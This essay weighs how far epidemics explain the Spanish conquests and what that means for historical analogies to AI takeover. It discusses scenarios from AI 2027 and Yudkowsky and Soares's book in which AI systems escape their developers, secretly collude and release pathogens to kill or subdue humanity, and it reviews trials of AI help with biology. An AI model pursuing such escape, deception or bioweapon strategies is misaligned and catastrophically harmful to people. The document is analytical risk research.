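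Barnett also pointed to Africa. Europeans did not conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better weapons than the Aztecs and Incas. He thought this was because Africans had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo replied that if tropical fevers kept Europeans out of Africa, its long independence was not evidence that their other advantages were too small to conquer it. His case would have been hurt more if healthy Europeans had invaded and lost.

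Kokotajlo had two main answers. He pointed out that disease had not helped Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who was his third example. He also argued that disease helped the Spaniards only indirectly, by weakening the defenders and throwing their societies into disorder. Disorder has other causes too, including civil wars, which are common. He therefore added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", and thought that this weakened it only slightly.

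Barnett found the new version close to trivial. If a country is already in complete disarray, it isn't surprising that a well-organized group can take it over, and he saw no reason to assume that AI systems would appear in such a world. He thought the cause of the disarray would be the thing to study. At one point Kokotajlo said he was somewhat close to being convinced. But after reading what he called "three giant history books", he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

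### The predictions he registered

Before reading any of those books, Kokotajlo published predictions about what he would find, so that he could not later convince himself he had known it all along. He graded them afterward. These are his predictions about disease, along with one about technology.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Right, though the book gave no figures |
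| He would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease | 80% | Right |
| He would find written evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control afterward | 60% | Somewhere between ambiguous and wrong |
| Disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing native troop numbers and starting a civil war | 70% | Right |
| Cortés's most useful technologies were, in order, steel armor, horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | Wrong, because horses came first |

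The second prediction matters most here, and it is easy to satisfy. Suppose Cortés had a 20 percent chance of winning without smallpox and an 80 percent chance with it. Kokotajlo's prediction would be correct, but the epidemic would have quadrupled Cortés's chances, and Barnett could fairly call it the main cause of the victory. After reading the book, Kokotajlo estimated the chance without disease as "definitely >10% and possibly >50%". That estimate supports his claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but it doesn't support dropping the caveat altogether.

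He also graded his own work, and some of the predictions were about what he himself would conclude. One reader praised him for publishing the predictions but complained that it was unclear what would count as getting them right.

Another reader objected to the book, William Prescott's 1840s history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, saying that historians of that period had little awareness of their own slant and lacked many of the documents now available. Kokotajlo looked at the modern books the reader recommended and thought they were arguably more slanted, because they argued for a thesis while Prescott mostly told the story. The reader replied that anyone who tells a story selects what goes into it, and that the modern authors at least say how they select.

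The age of Prescott's book does matter for the second prediction. Kokotajlo gave Cortés good odds partly because, in Prescott's account, Cortés had ruled all of Mexico for months before smallpox arrived. Cortés himself is a major source for this claim, and he had a reason to make it, because if Moctezuma had already submitted to Spain, the war that followed was the suppression of a revolt rather than an unauthorized invasion. Some modern historians doubt that Moctezuma ever gave up control. If they are right, Cortés had achieved less before the epidemic than Kokotajlo believed, and his chances without it were probably lower. But Kokotajlo also read Charles Mann's more recent *1491* and *1493* and a book on the Portuguese, and they didn't change his mind.

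### Whether the loss leaves 1,000 to 1 or 10 to 1

Kokotajlo repeatedly made one argument that he said the disagreement depended on. Suppose defenders outnumber attackers by 10,000 to 1 and a disease kills 90 percent of the defenders. If their strength falls in proportion to their numbers, the attackers are still outnumbered 1,000 to 1. A victory at those odds is nearly as surprising as one at 10,000 to 1, so disease can't be most of the explanation.

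Barnett answered that a society that has lost 90 percent of its people has also lost its chain of command and hardly counts as a civilization anymore. Another reader reasoned that if the collapse of coordination reduces the defenders' strength by 99.9 percent, the odds fall to 10 to 1, and a small group with good weapons and a surprise attack might well overcome them. Barnett said this summary described his position fairly well.

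It is easier to compare the two positions if they are written as one formula:

Remaining odds = 10,000 × (share of defenders who survive)^k

Here k stands for how steeply strength falls as people die. Kokotajlo's assumption corresponds to k = 1, and Barnett's to k = 3, because a tenth cubed is a thousandth. Neither man proposed this formula, and real societies won't follow it exactly, but it allows the same comparison for smaller losses.

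| Share of defenders killed | Odds if k = 1 | Odds if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 5,000 to 1 | 1,250 to 1 |
| 25% | 7,500 to 1 | about 4,200 to 1 |

The 90 percent figure is too high for the wars themselves, because it describes the fall in population over many decades. Kokotajlo noticed this later in the exchange and suggested about half instead. Smallpox more likely killed between a fifth and a third of the people of central Mexico in 1520. At a loss of 25 percent, the attackers would still face odds of more than 4,000 to 1 even under Barnett's assumption, and k would have to be about 24 to bring the odds down to 10 to 1. If smallpox decided the war in Mexico, it must have done so by killing particular people at a bad moment, such as a ruler in his third month of office.

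The starting figure is misleading too, because it compares the defenders with the Spaniards alone. By Kokotajlo's figures, the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors at the final siege. Cortés's native allies closed almost all of the gap in numbers. With them, he was outnumbered by less than 4 to 1 at worst, and he may have had the larger army.

Kokotajlo moved toward this view himself in a talk that June. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the attacker persuades people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and people tend to obey whichever claimant they expect others to obey. One commenter argued, and Kokotajlo agreed, that population ratios are therefore the wrong measure. On this argument, if conquering one group helps an attacker conquer the next, conquest spreads somewhat like an infection.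 Once the attacker's advantage passes a threshold, how far the conquest goes depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer.

If each town an attacker wins over brings in 0.9 further towns on average (the numbers here are invented), the campaign dies out. An epidemic that raised the figure only slightly, to 1.1, would turn that failure into an expanding conquest. If the figure was already 1.5, an epidemic that raised it to 1.8 would only speed up a victory that was likely anyway. So a modest loss of life could have been decisive in Mexico, but only if Cortés was near the threshold of one further town per town won when smallpox arrived.

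### What would settle the disagreement

Kokotajlo said he would concede he was wrong if historians found that the confusion caused by disease had made people accept offers from the conquistadors that they would otherwise have refused. He expected to read instead that Cortés's allies hated Tenochtitlan and saw a chance to be rid of it. The evidence from Mexico mostly supports him, although the epidemic helped Cortés keep some of these allies.

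Epidemics also matter less to the comparison if the defenders could still organize large armies afterward. The economic historian Philip Hoffman points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that the survivors in Tenochtitlan held out through a hard three-month siege. In 1536, after an epidemic, a civil war and the loss of two emperors, the Incas surrounded the city of Cuzco with more than 100,000 men and kept them in the field for about a year. A state that had lost 99.9 percent of its strength could not have done this. The 190 Spaniards in the city held out even though they were outnumbered by more than 500 to 1, not counting their native helpers.

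Hoffman concludes that disease alone doesn't explain the conquest of the Americas. One of his reasons is that Middle Eastern, Chinese, Japanese and South Asian invaders would have had the same immunity as the Spaniards, so immunity can't explain why the conquerors were European. That is correct, but why they were European is a separate question from why they won. An advantage that several possible invaders share can still be what lets the first to arrive win.

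Barnett argued that an epidemic damages coordination more than a war with the same death toll, because an outside enemy tends to unite people, while people who don't understand an epidemic may blame each other or their gods. Many survivors are also too sick to work or fight. His example was the plague of Athens, which he said had arguably made the city lose its war with Sparta.

Athens is a good test because its plague hardly touched the Spartans' homeland, according to Thucydides, who caught the disease and survived. The plague began in 430 BC, during the war with Sparta. It killed perhaps a quarter of the Athenians or more, and probably killed their best-known leader, Pericles, the next year. It weakened the city and may have contributed to its eventual defeat, but Athens kept functioning as a state and fought on for another quarter of a century, during which it launched a huge invasion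 of Sicily.

Kokotajlo suggested looking at Europe after the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to half of the population between 1347 and 1351. If small groups of outsiders had often seized large regions in the turmoil, he said, that would be good evidence that disease was very important. He predicted that they mostly hadn't, and he seems to have been right. Kings died and labor became scarce, but the kingdoms survived, and England and France soon resumed their war.

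The nearest thing to a counterexample is the rise of the Ottomans. In 1354, when they were still a small Turkish state, they occupied Gallipoli, on the European side of the Dardanelles, after an earthquake wrecked it. Plague and civil war had already weakened the Byzantine Empire, which ruled the town. But the Ottomans already had a state nearby, one side in the civil war had brought them in as allies, and they needed another 99 years to take Constantinople.

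The Black Death is strong evidence against Barnett's estimate of how badly mass death damages coordination. It is weaker evidence on whether disease helps an invader, because it struck potential invaders too. The same problem affects another reader's suggestion that the sixth-century Plague of Justinian stopped the Roman Empire from reuniting and that later outbreaks helped the early Muslim conquests. Kokotajlo accepted that plagues can be important, but noted that no wandering band of a thousand men had taken over the empire.

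### Conquests without the disease advantage

Albuquerque is the most useful case for Kokotajlo, because South Asians had the same immunity as the Portuguese. Portugal had about 1.5 million people and was trying to control a trade that supported many millions. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons, but he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca the next year. Gelber, in the *Literary Review*, writes that within two decades of their arrival the Portuguese commanded the sea lanes from East Africa and the Persian Gulf to the Malay Peninsula.

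G. V. Scammell argued in *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia in the Sixteenth Century* (1980) that European success came largely from exploiting local conflicts and recruiting local people. At Goa, Albuquerque took on mercenaries, war elephants, musicians and dancing girls. His approach resembles what Cortés did in Mexico, and it did not require an epidemic.

But Albuquerque did not overthrow an empire. Barnett said Albuquerque had mostly captured trading ports, and thought disease explained why the Portuguese had stopped there. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was itself a state, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. He also said the Portuguese advantages were mainly naval. That would explain why they won ports and not the interior, because a fleet can supply a port and can leave if the battle goes badly.

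The political scientist Jason Sharman is more skeptical of European power than either of them. His *Myths of military revolution* (2018) attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference toward strong non-Western states. According to a review in the Asian Review of Books, his *Empires of the Weak* (2019) treats the Americas as a special case because of disease. Elsewhere, until well into the eighteenth century, Europeans held at most some coastal ports, often only because the local ruler allowed it.

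Small European forces brought down whole empires quickly in the one region where disease strongly favored them, and mostly took ports elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence for Barnett, but it is confounded because Native American armies also had no horses, iron or steel, and no experience of fighting anyone who did. Some military historians think these disadvantages would have been overwhelming even without the epidemics. If so, the epidemics should only slightly reduce the conquests' value as precedents, but Kokotajlo's second step is still doubtful because the Spanish lead in weapons was much larger than he allowed.

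Plassey, which also came up in the exchange, is a closer parallel to an AI takeover. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 troops of the English East India Company, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was more than ten times as large. Clive had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept his large force out of the fighting. The Company then made Mir Jafar ruler, and within eight years it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Clive did not benefit from an epidemic that hit his enemies harder than his own side. But a conspiracy already existed at court, and because the Company had been trading in India for about 150 years, he knew far more about local politics than Cortés did when he landed.

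Both cases support part of Kokotajlo's argument. Without help from disease, a small force can take valuable positions, and it can take a rich province if it corrupts the defenders' commanders. Neither case shows a few hundred newcomers bringing down an empire within two or three years.

### The expeditions that failed

All of these cases are famous because the attackers won. Kokotajlo denied that he had picked them to suit his thesis. He had never heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, but the cases of Cortés and Pizarro led him to expect others like them, and he went looking for one. His correct prediction deserves some credit, but a search for successful conquests does not turn up failed ones. The cases also aren't fully independent, since Pizarro had interviewed Cortés and copied his strategy.

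When someone at the June talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too, and that there had probably been failed attempts to conquer India as well. Nobody in the discussion produced a proper count, which matters because three successes in six attempts would support a very different estimate from three in sixty.

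Pánfilo de Narváez, whose fleet had brought smallpox to Mexico, led one of the failures. He landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and four of those who marched inland with him reached Mexico alive. The people of Florida presumably had little more exposure to smallpox than the Aztecs had. The following table adds his expedition to the other cases.

| | Quick success | Failure, or a very slow conquest |
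|---|---|---|
| Disease favored the invaders | Mexico, and perhaps Peru | Florida in 1528, Yucatán, the Chichimecs, the Araucanians |
| Disease did not favor the invaders | Albuquerque's ports, Plassey | Portuguese and Habsburg campaigns in North Africa |

The two powers committed huge numbers of men and a great deal of money to the North African campaigns, so these were not small-force takeovers. But they show that Europeans could lose near home even when they could draw on all their resources. The reviewer in the Asian Review of Books quotes Sharman's complaint that people string together victories from Cortés to Plassey and produce "a false story of four centuries of Western dominance".

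The top row suggests that susceptibility to disease was not enough to make a people easy to conquer, and the bottom row suggests that small forces sometimes won without this advantage. We can't estimate the probability of success in either row from the table, because the cases aren't a random sample. Barnett has since made the same point about analogies for AI in general. He thinks anyone estimating from historical examples should search for all the relevant ones, including those that suggest the opposite conclusion.

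### How large the discount should be

The discount for epidemic luck is the amount by which a conquest counts for less as a precedent because an epidemic helped it. To calculate it, split the chance of a takeover according to whether the defenders are in a crisis when the attack comes:

P(takeover) = P(crisis) × P(takeover given crisis) + P(no crisis) × P(takeover given no crisis)

A conquest helped by an epidemic is evidence about only one of these terms, the chance of a takeover given a crisis. It doesn't show how often crises happen, and it shows little about how the attackers would have done against healthy defenders.

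Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds 50 percent of the time when the defenders are in a crisis and 10 percent of the time when they aren't, and that there is a 10 percent chance of a crisis at the time of the attack. The overall chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. Applying the crisis figure to every attack would give 0.5, which is more than three times as high. The discount is the difference between the two, 0.36.

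Rearranging the formula shows where the discount comes from:

Discount = P(no crisis) × [P(takeover given crisis) − P(takeover given no crisis)]

The discount is large only if crises are uncommon and greatly affect the outcome. If either condition fails, it approaches zero. The positions in the debate differ mostly in the numbers they imply, as these values, also invented, illustrate.

| Assumption | Chance of a crisis | Success in a crisis | Success without one | Overall chance | Discount |
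|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crises are rare and nearly essential | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Crises are rare and helpful | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Crises are common and helpful | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Crises are rare and make little difference | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The first row is close to Barnett's view. The third is Kokotajlo's position when he added the caveat, because he thought times of chaos were easy to come by. The last is his position after he withdrew the caveat.

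The third row is easy to misuse because "crisis" can mean a virgin-soil epidemic or any civil war or period of unrest. Under the broader definition, crises are more common, but most of them will weaken the defenders less than smallpox did in Mexico. The chance of success in a crisis should then be lower than the success rate from the worst epidemics.

An attacker may also be able to choose when to strike. If a crisis has a 10 percent chance of occurring in any year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65 percent. With the success rates from the worked example, an attacker willing to wait ten years for a crisis would have an overall chance of success of about 0.36 rather than 0.14. Cortés and Pizarro got their crises by luck, but an attacker who could wait would need less luck. Waiting also carries risks, because the defenders might find the attacker or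 a rival might move first.

The conquest of Mexico should probably count for moderately less as a precedent, because smallpox disrupted the Aztec leadership at a critical time, although Cortés already had his most important ally by then. The conquest of Peru should count for only slightly less because of an epidemic, since it is uncertain what killed the emperor. Peru's civil war is a separate reason to give the case less weight, but only a little less, because civil wars are common. Albuquerque's conquests and Plassey shouldn't count for less because of disease, although the Plassey conspiracy was also a piece of luck.

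How much a discount for epidemics matters also depends on how the precedent is used. Kokotajlo mainly wanted to refute the claim that an attacker must be stronger than everyone else combined. One counterexample is enough for that, and the conquest of Mexico is still one after the discount, because the Aztecs remained far stronger than the Spaniards on paper even after smallpox. The discount matters much more for estimating how likely a takeover is.

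### What a precedent without disease would leave open

Even a perfect precedent, with no epidemic and no civil war, would show only what can happen when attackers have certain advantages. Evidence about AI systems would still be needed to show that they have those advantages. Kokotajlo acknowledged this at the start of his post, calling the cases suggestive and denying that they prove anything about AI.

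The difference is clearest for experience, which Kokotajlo thought was the source of the conquistadors' cunning. By his account, the Incas had heard nothing of the Aztecs' fate, while Pizarro had learned from Cortés, who conquered them. In an AI takeover this would be partly reversed, because no AI system would have carried out a takeover before, while people have been writing about the danger for decades. Superior intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience, as Kokotajlo suggests, but the sixteenth-century conquests are no test of that because the two sides were equally intelligent.

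Kokotajlo later discussed a case in which the defenders were well informed. When an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, the Japanese government had already learned from the Dutch that it was coming, and the man in charge kept well away from the visitors. Japan had inferior weapons but kept its independence and modernized within a few decades. Kokotajlo thought that Japan's knowledge of the outside world played some part, though he suspected that Japanese unity and more limited American aims may have mattered more.

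The conquistadors also had a powerful state behind them, or could pretend they did. Cortés's claim to speak for the king of Spain helped him get a hearing, even while his own superiors were trying to arrest him. It isn't obvious what would give an AI system similar standing. Kokotajlo suggests that it could tell people every later AI would give them the same advice, so they might as well cooperate with the first one.

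## Diseases that kill people and cannot infect machines

The most literal equivalent of smallpox would be another human disease. AI systems are programs running on computer chips, so nothing that infects human cells can infect them. The Spaniards were less protected, because they were immune only to diseases they had already had.

An epidemic among humans would still do AI systems some harm, because people keep the power stations and chip factories running. If an AI system had recruited human followers, they would also fall ill at about the same rate as its opponents, as Cortés's native allies did.

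### Three ways a pandemic could start

A pandemic might arise naturally, or AI systems might start one as part of an attack. People might also cause one, deliberately or by accident, using skills learned from AI tools. All three would harm people but not machines, though they differ on the other tests.

| Test | Natural pandemic | Pandemic that people cause with AI help | Pandemic that AI systems release |
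|---|---|---|---|
| Harms humans much more than AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker did not have to plan it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comes before or during the contest | Only by coincidence | Somewhat more likely | Yes, if the attacker can choose |
| Damages leadership and coordination | Usually a little | Depends on how deadly it is | Possibly a great deal |
| Spares what the attacker needs | Machines but not workers | Machines but not workers | Machines, and perhaps some workers |

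A natural pandemic needs no planning, but it would coincide with an AI takeover only by chance, and recent pandemics have done little damage to governments. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. That is about 0.2 percent of the world's population, while smallpox probably killed at least a fifth of the people of central Mexico in 1520. When the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, went into intensive care in April 2020, his foreign secretary stood in for him and the government kept working. No worldwide pandemic in modern times has come close to the death rate in Mexico, though one that did might do far more harm to a modern state.

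AI systems that released a pathogen could choose when to release it, and might be able to do more damage to the people in charge. But they would have to plan and carry out the attack, so the pathogen should be classed as a weapon.

A pandemic that people caused with AI help is the closest match to Mexico's smallpox epidemic of 1520. An AI system seeking power would not have planned it, and a different system might have provided the help. Nobody planned to bring smallpox to Mexico either, but it arrived in the same years as Cortés because Spanish ships carried both. Similarly, if progress in AI makes dangerous biology easier, outbreaks become more likely in the same period in which AI systems might become capable of a takeover. How much more likely depends largely on how much AI tools help people without expert training, which researchers have begun to test.

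### How much AI tools help beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to build a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI chatbots. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the chatbots ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

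Three of the tasks made up a core sequence. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 (5.2 percent) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The chatbots seemed to help a little with individual tasks. People who had them tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish. In an analysis the researchers added after seeing the results, chatbot users were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, chatbot users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

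The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline numbers make it seem. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the chatbot group to finish the core sequence. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't show that even the successful participants could have carried out a real project. The trial covers only the chatbots of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as a worst-case estimate.

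Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already argued, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments rely too heavily on the barrier of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If beginners need less of it than assessors assume, the assessments give a false sense of security. The trial gives some support to each side. Very few people completed the core sequence, but one task that the researchers had expected to be hard because they thought it required tacit knowledge proved much easier, and more than half the people without chatbots managed it.

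AI companies set their own biological risk levels, and these also mostly concern what a model might help a person do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, designed for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent that July, and GPT-5 in August, as "High" capability in biology, a level with a similar definition. Both companies described these decisions as precautions in their system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its agent had.

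Two companies assigned these levels because they were no longer confident enough to release certain models without extra protection. That doesn't establish that anyone has become able to cause a pandemic, or that a model could do it by itself. Trial participants with chatbots could use Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, and nearly all of them still failed to complete the core sequence. But the trial was too small to show that the companies were wrong to be careful.

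Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, which is one reason informed people still disagree about how worried to be. There is even less evidence about an AI system acting for itself. Such a system may have the knowledge that beginners lack, but it would need people or robots to do the physical work, so a trial of beginners measures only part of the problem.

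### What disease does in takeover scenarios

Barnett, who had told Kokotajlo that disease explained the Spanish victories, thought the main lesson of the conquests was that pandemics can kill enormous numbers of people. He wanted researchers to ask whether AI systems might cause them. He suggested that even a small, technologically primitive tribe could take over the world if it was immune to diseases that were killing everyone else. It would only have to wait and then settle the land, as he said Europeans had arguably done in America. Kokotajlo agreed that AI-made pandemics deserved study, and he suspected that causing them would not be very hard for an AI generally smarter than people. But he did not think this undermined his own argument about technology and cunning.

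Waiting would work only if the disease killed nearly everyone. The New England epidemic that William Bradford described was that deadly, but in Mexico the survivors still had a state and an army, and Cortés had to besiege their capital for three months. Barnett's proposal also involves an epidemic that an attacker makes. Nobody planned the epidemics that aided the conquests, so they don't show whether an AI system could make one.

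Kokotajlo later co-wrote a takeover scenario that includes a pandemic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines in detail how AI might develop over the following years, and it has two endings. In the darker one, the United States refuses to slow AI development because it is racing China. The AI systems win the trust of officials, take over the planning of the economy and the armed forces, and by the end of 2028 are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese systems then secretly agree to cooperate against humans. In mid-2030 their joint successor decides that people are in the way of its factories and releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones kill the few survivors.

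In this story, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. The AI releases the pathogen two and a half years later, when it has already captured governments and the media and everyone knows that it could overpower them. In the short version of AI 2027, the AI also waits until it has built enough robots before it releases the weapon. So the disease fails the test of timing as well as the test of planning. It clears land for an AI that has already won and would rule the world without it. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's 2020 argument that disease played a minor part in the Spanish victories.

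Disease plays a larger part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book's central story follows an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it and spreads through the world's computers. But Sable still depends on human industry, and it can't reach some of the military laboratories that are building rivals. To weaken human control without wrecking the infrastructure it runs on, it secretly causes a pandemic.

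Six months later a tenth of the world's population is dead, and AI researchers have died at an especially high rate. People have turned over every advanced chip they have to copies of Sable's public version, which work out a treatment for each patient. The shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation, and robots gradually replace the dead. Sable becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at almost everything, only after this.

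This pandemic helps Sable in many of the ways smallpox helped Cortés. Its death toll of a tenth is at the low end of McCaa's range for Mexico in 1520, but in both cases the disruption matters more than the number of deaths. Sable wanted a disease that would let it choose whom to save. That choice gives it a kind of patronage, similar to what Cortés gained by naming successors to the dead lords. People also blame a human researcher for the outbreak, so they have no outside enemy to unite against. Barnett had argued in 2020 that the lack of an outside enemy was one reason epidemics harm coordination more than wars do.

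But Sable planned all of this, so its pandemic is still a weapon. The plan works only if doctors and governments trust the AI with the cure and nobody traces the outbreak back to it. Cortés took no such risk, because he had no part in starting the epidemic.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that a takeover would need a pandemic. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that they present the story only as an example. The only part they offer as a prediction is that humanity loses. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. They could as easily have had the company tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped from its first night of testing straight to superintelligence, which would have left out the chapter with the pandemic.

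### Survivors, isolation and defenses

A common objection is that pandemics leave survivors. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, examined it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by asking whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would try to.

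A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The RAND team nevertheless judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because an AI could probably kill nearly everyone the disease reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off. To cause extinction, the AI would have to find those people too, after the society that had supported it had begun to collapse.

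Vermeer thinks such an AI would fail unless it adopted human extinction as a goal, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep running without humans. None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely difficult to carry out. This is strong evidence against a natural or accidental pandemic wiping out humanity by itself.

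It counts much less against a takeover, because a takeover doesn't require extinction. The Spaniards gained control of Mexico while most of its people were still alive. Much of the public argument confuses takeover with extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when people in the AI industry estimate the probability of "doom", some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization. It adds that there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

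Control and extinction would also require different things of a disease. If a quarter of the world's people died, about six billion would be left, and any state that kept its government and army could still fight, as Athens did after its plague and European states did after the Black Death. An attacker who wanted control would have to exploit the disorder before the defenders recovered, while one who wanted extinction would have to reach even the most isolated villages.

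Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) replies that the survivors would not matter once humans had lost control. An AI in charge of the world could take as long as it liked to kill them, and it could make people do part of the work, as the perpetrators of many historical genocides did. This is a reasonable answer to RAND's claim that extinction would be hard to cause, but it assumes that the AI has already taken over by some other means. Disease might then explain how people died, as in *AI 2027*, but it wouldn't explain how they lost power.

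People can also defend themselves by staying apart and by developing vaccines, which they had within a year of identifying the virus behind COVID-19. But in a contest for power, people who isolate have more trouble organizing and rely more on computers to do it. Isolation also works only if people know that a disease is spreading, and in *AI 2027* the infection causes no alarm until almost everyone has it.

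In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that a world in which AI can do such things would also have much better defenses than today's. He objects that *AI 2027* gives one side extraordinary new powers and leaves the other roughly where it is now. If both sides had those powers, he thinks, death by pandemic would be far from certain. Buterin also proposes that individuals should have their own loyal AI systems. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of the post, Kokotajlo answers that in the darker ending humanity never learns how to make loyal AI.

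They disagree mainly about which side the defenders' AI systems would be on, which has little to do with biology. If people had trustworthy systems roughly as capable as the attacker's, Buterin would probably be right that a pandemic could fail. If every advanced system were working against them, better medical technology might not help, nor might a detection network that relied on those systems, because the attacker would be running both.

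RAND's later work still treats better detection as worthwhile. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for the American government from a series of exercises based on a scenario called "Viral Uplift", and its proposals include better biological surveillance and early warning. These measures would also help against natural pandemics and human attackers, so they would be worthwhile even if AI systems never attempted a takeover.

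Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that defenses of this kind would stop a superintelligence. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, another page on their book's website, argues that protecting the whole world against even the most obvious attacks would be harder than anything humanity has ever done, and almost certainly wouldn't be enough, because the AI would use whatever people had failed to protect. They think the time to stop it is before anyone builds it.

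Their book makes a related point with a parable, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, in which gods play a game with the species they have made. The god of humans expects to win because humans have brains. The god of smallpox objects that smallpox infects humans and they die, and the god of humans replies that smallpox will end quickly once those brains learn to fight it. Humans did eventually eradicate smallpox, so the parable is encouraging about natural diseases, which don't plan. But by the same reasoning, an attacker more intelligent than people would have the advantage over them. That is a good reason to doubt that today's defenses would be enough, but it applies to every form of attack, not just disease.

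### A modern population without immunity

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away, and they recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe.

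Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so many of the defenses of people, animals and plants might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. This would be a more serious weakness than the one smallpox exposed in Mexico, where people lacked acquired immunity but survivors gained it. Survivors of a mirror infection might gain much less protection.

Nobody would have been exposed to the disease as a child, so no human group would have the advantage the Spaniards had, and only machines would be safe. If the bacteria also killed crops and livestock, the isolated communities that Vermeer expects to survive a pandemic would have trouble finding enough to eat.

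## Whether people or AI systems suffer more when infrastructure fails

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, chose a pandemic partly to spare the infrastructure it ran on. If that infrastructure failed, people could starve or freeze to death, which machines can't. But a computer stops the moment it loses electricity, while a healthy person can live without it for decades, as almost everyone did before the twentieth century.

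### What each side needs

Whether people or AI systems suffer more depends on which service fails and for how long. The times below are rough, and those for people are mostly rules of thumb.

| Side | Need | How long it lasts without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Water | About three days |
| People | Food | Several weeks |
| People | Heat | Hours in severe cold, indefinitely in mild weather |
| People | Medicine | Minutes for someone on a ventilator, years for many others |
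| AI systems | Electricity | Seconds without backup, usually half a day to several days with it |
| AI systems | Cooling | Minutes at full load |
| AI systems | Networks | The machines keep running but lose contact with users and other sites at once |
| AI systems | Spare parts | Months or years, as chips, fans and disks wear out |

A failure of food supplies or heating harms people but leaves AI systems running, at least until the people who operate them stop coming to work. A network failure does more harm to AI systems, which can do little if they can't communicate with the outside world. AI systems also need cooling, which can fail while the power is still on. During a heat wave in July 2022, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down machines in London.

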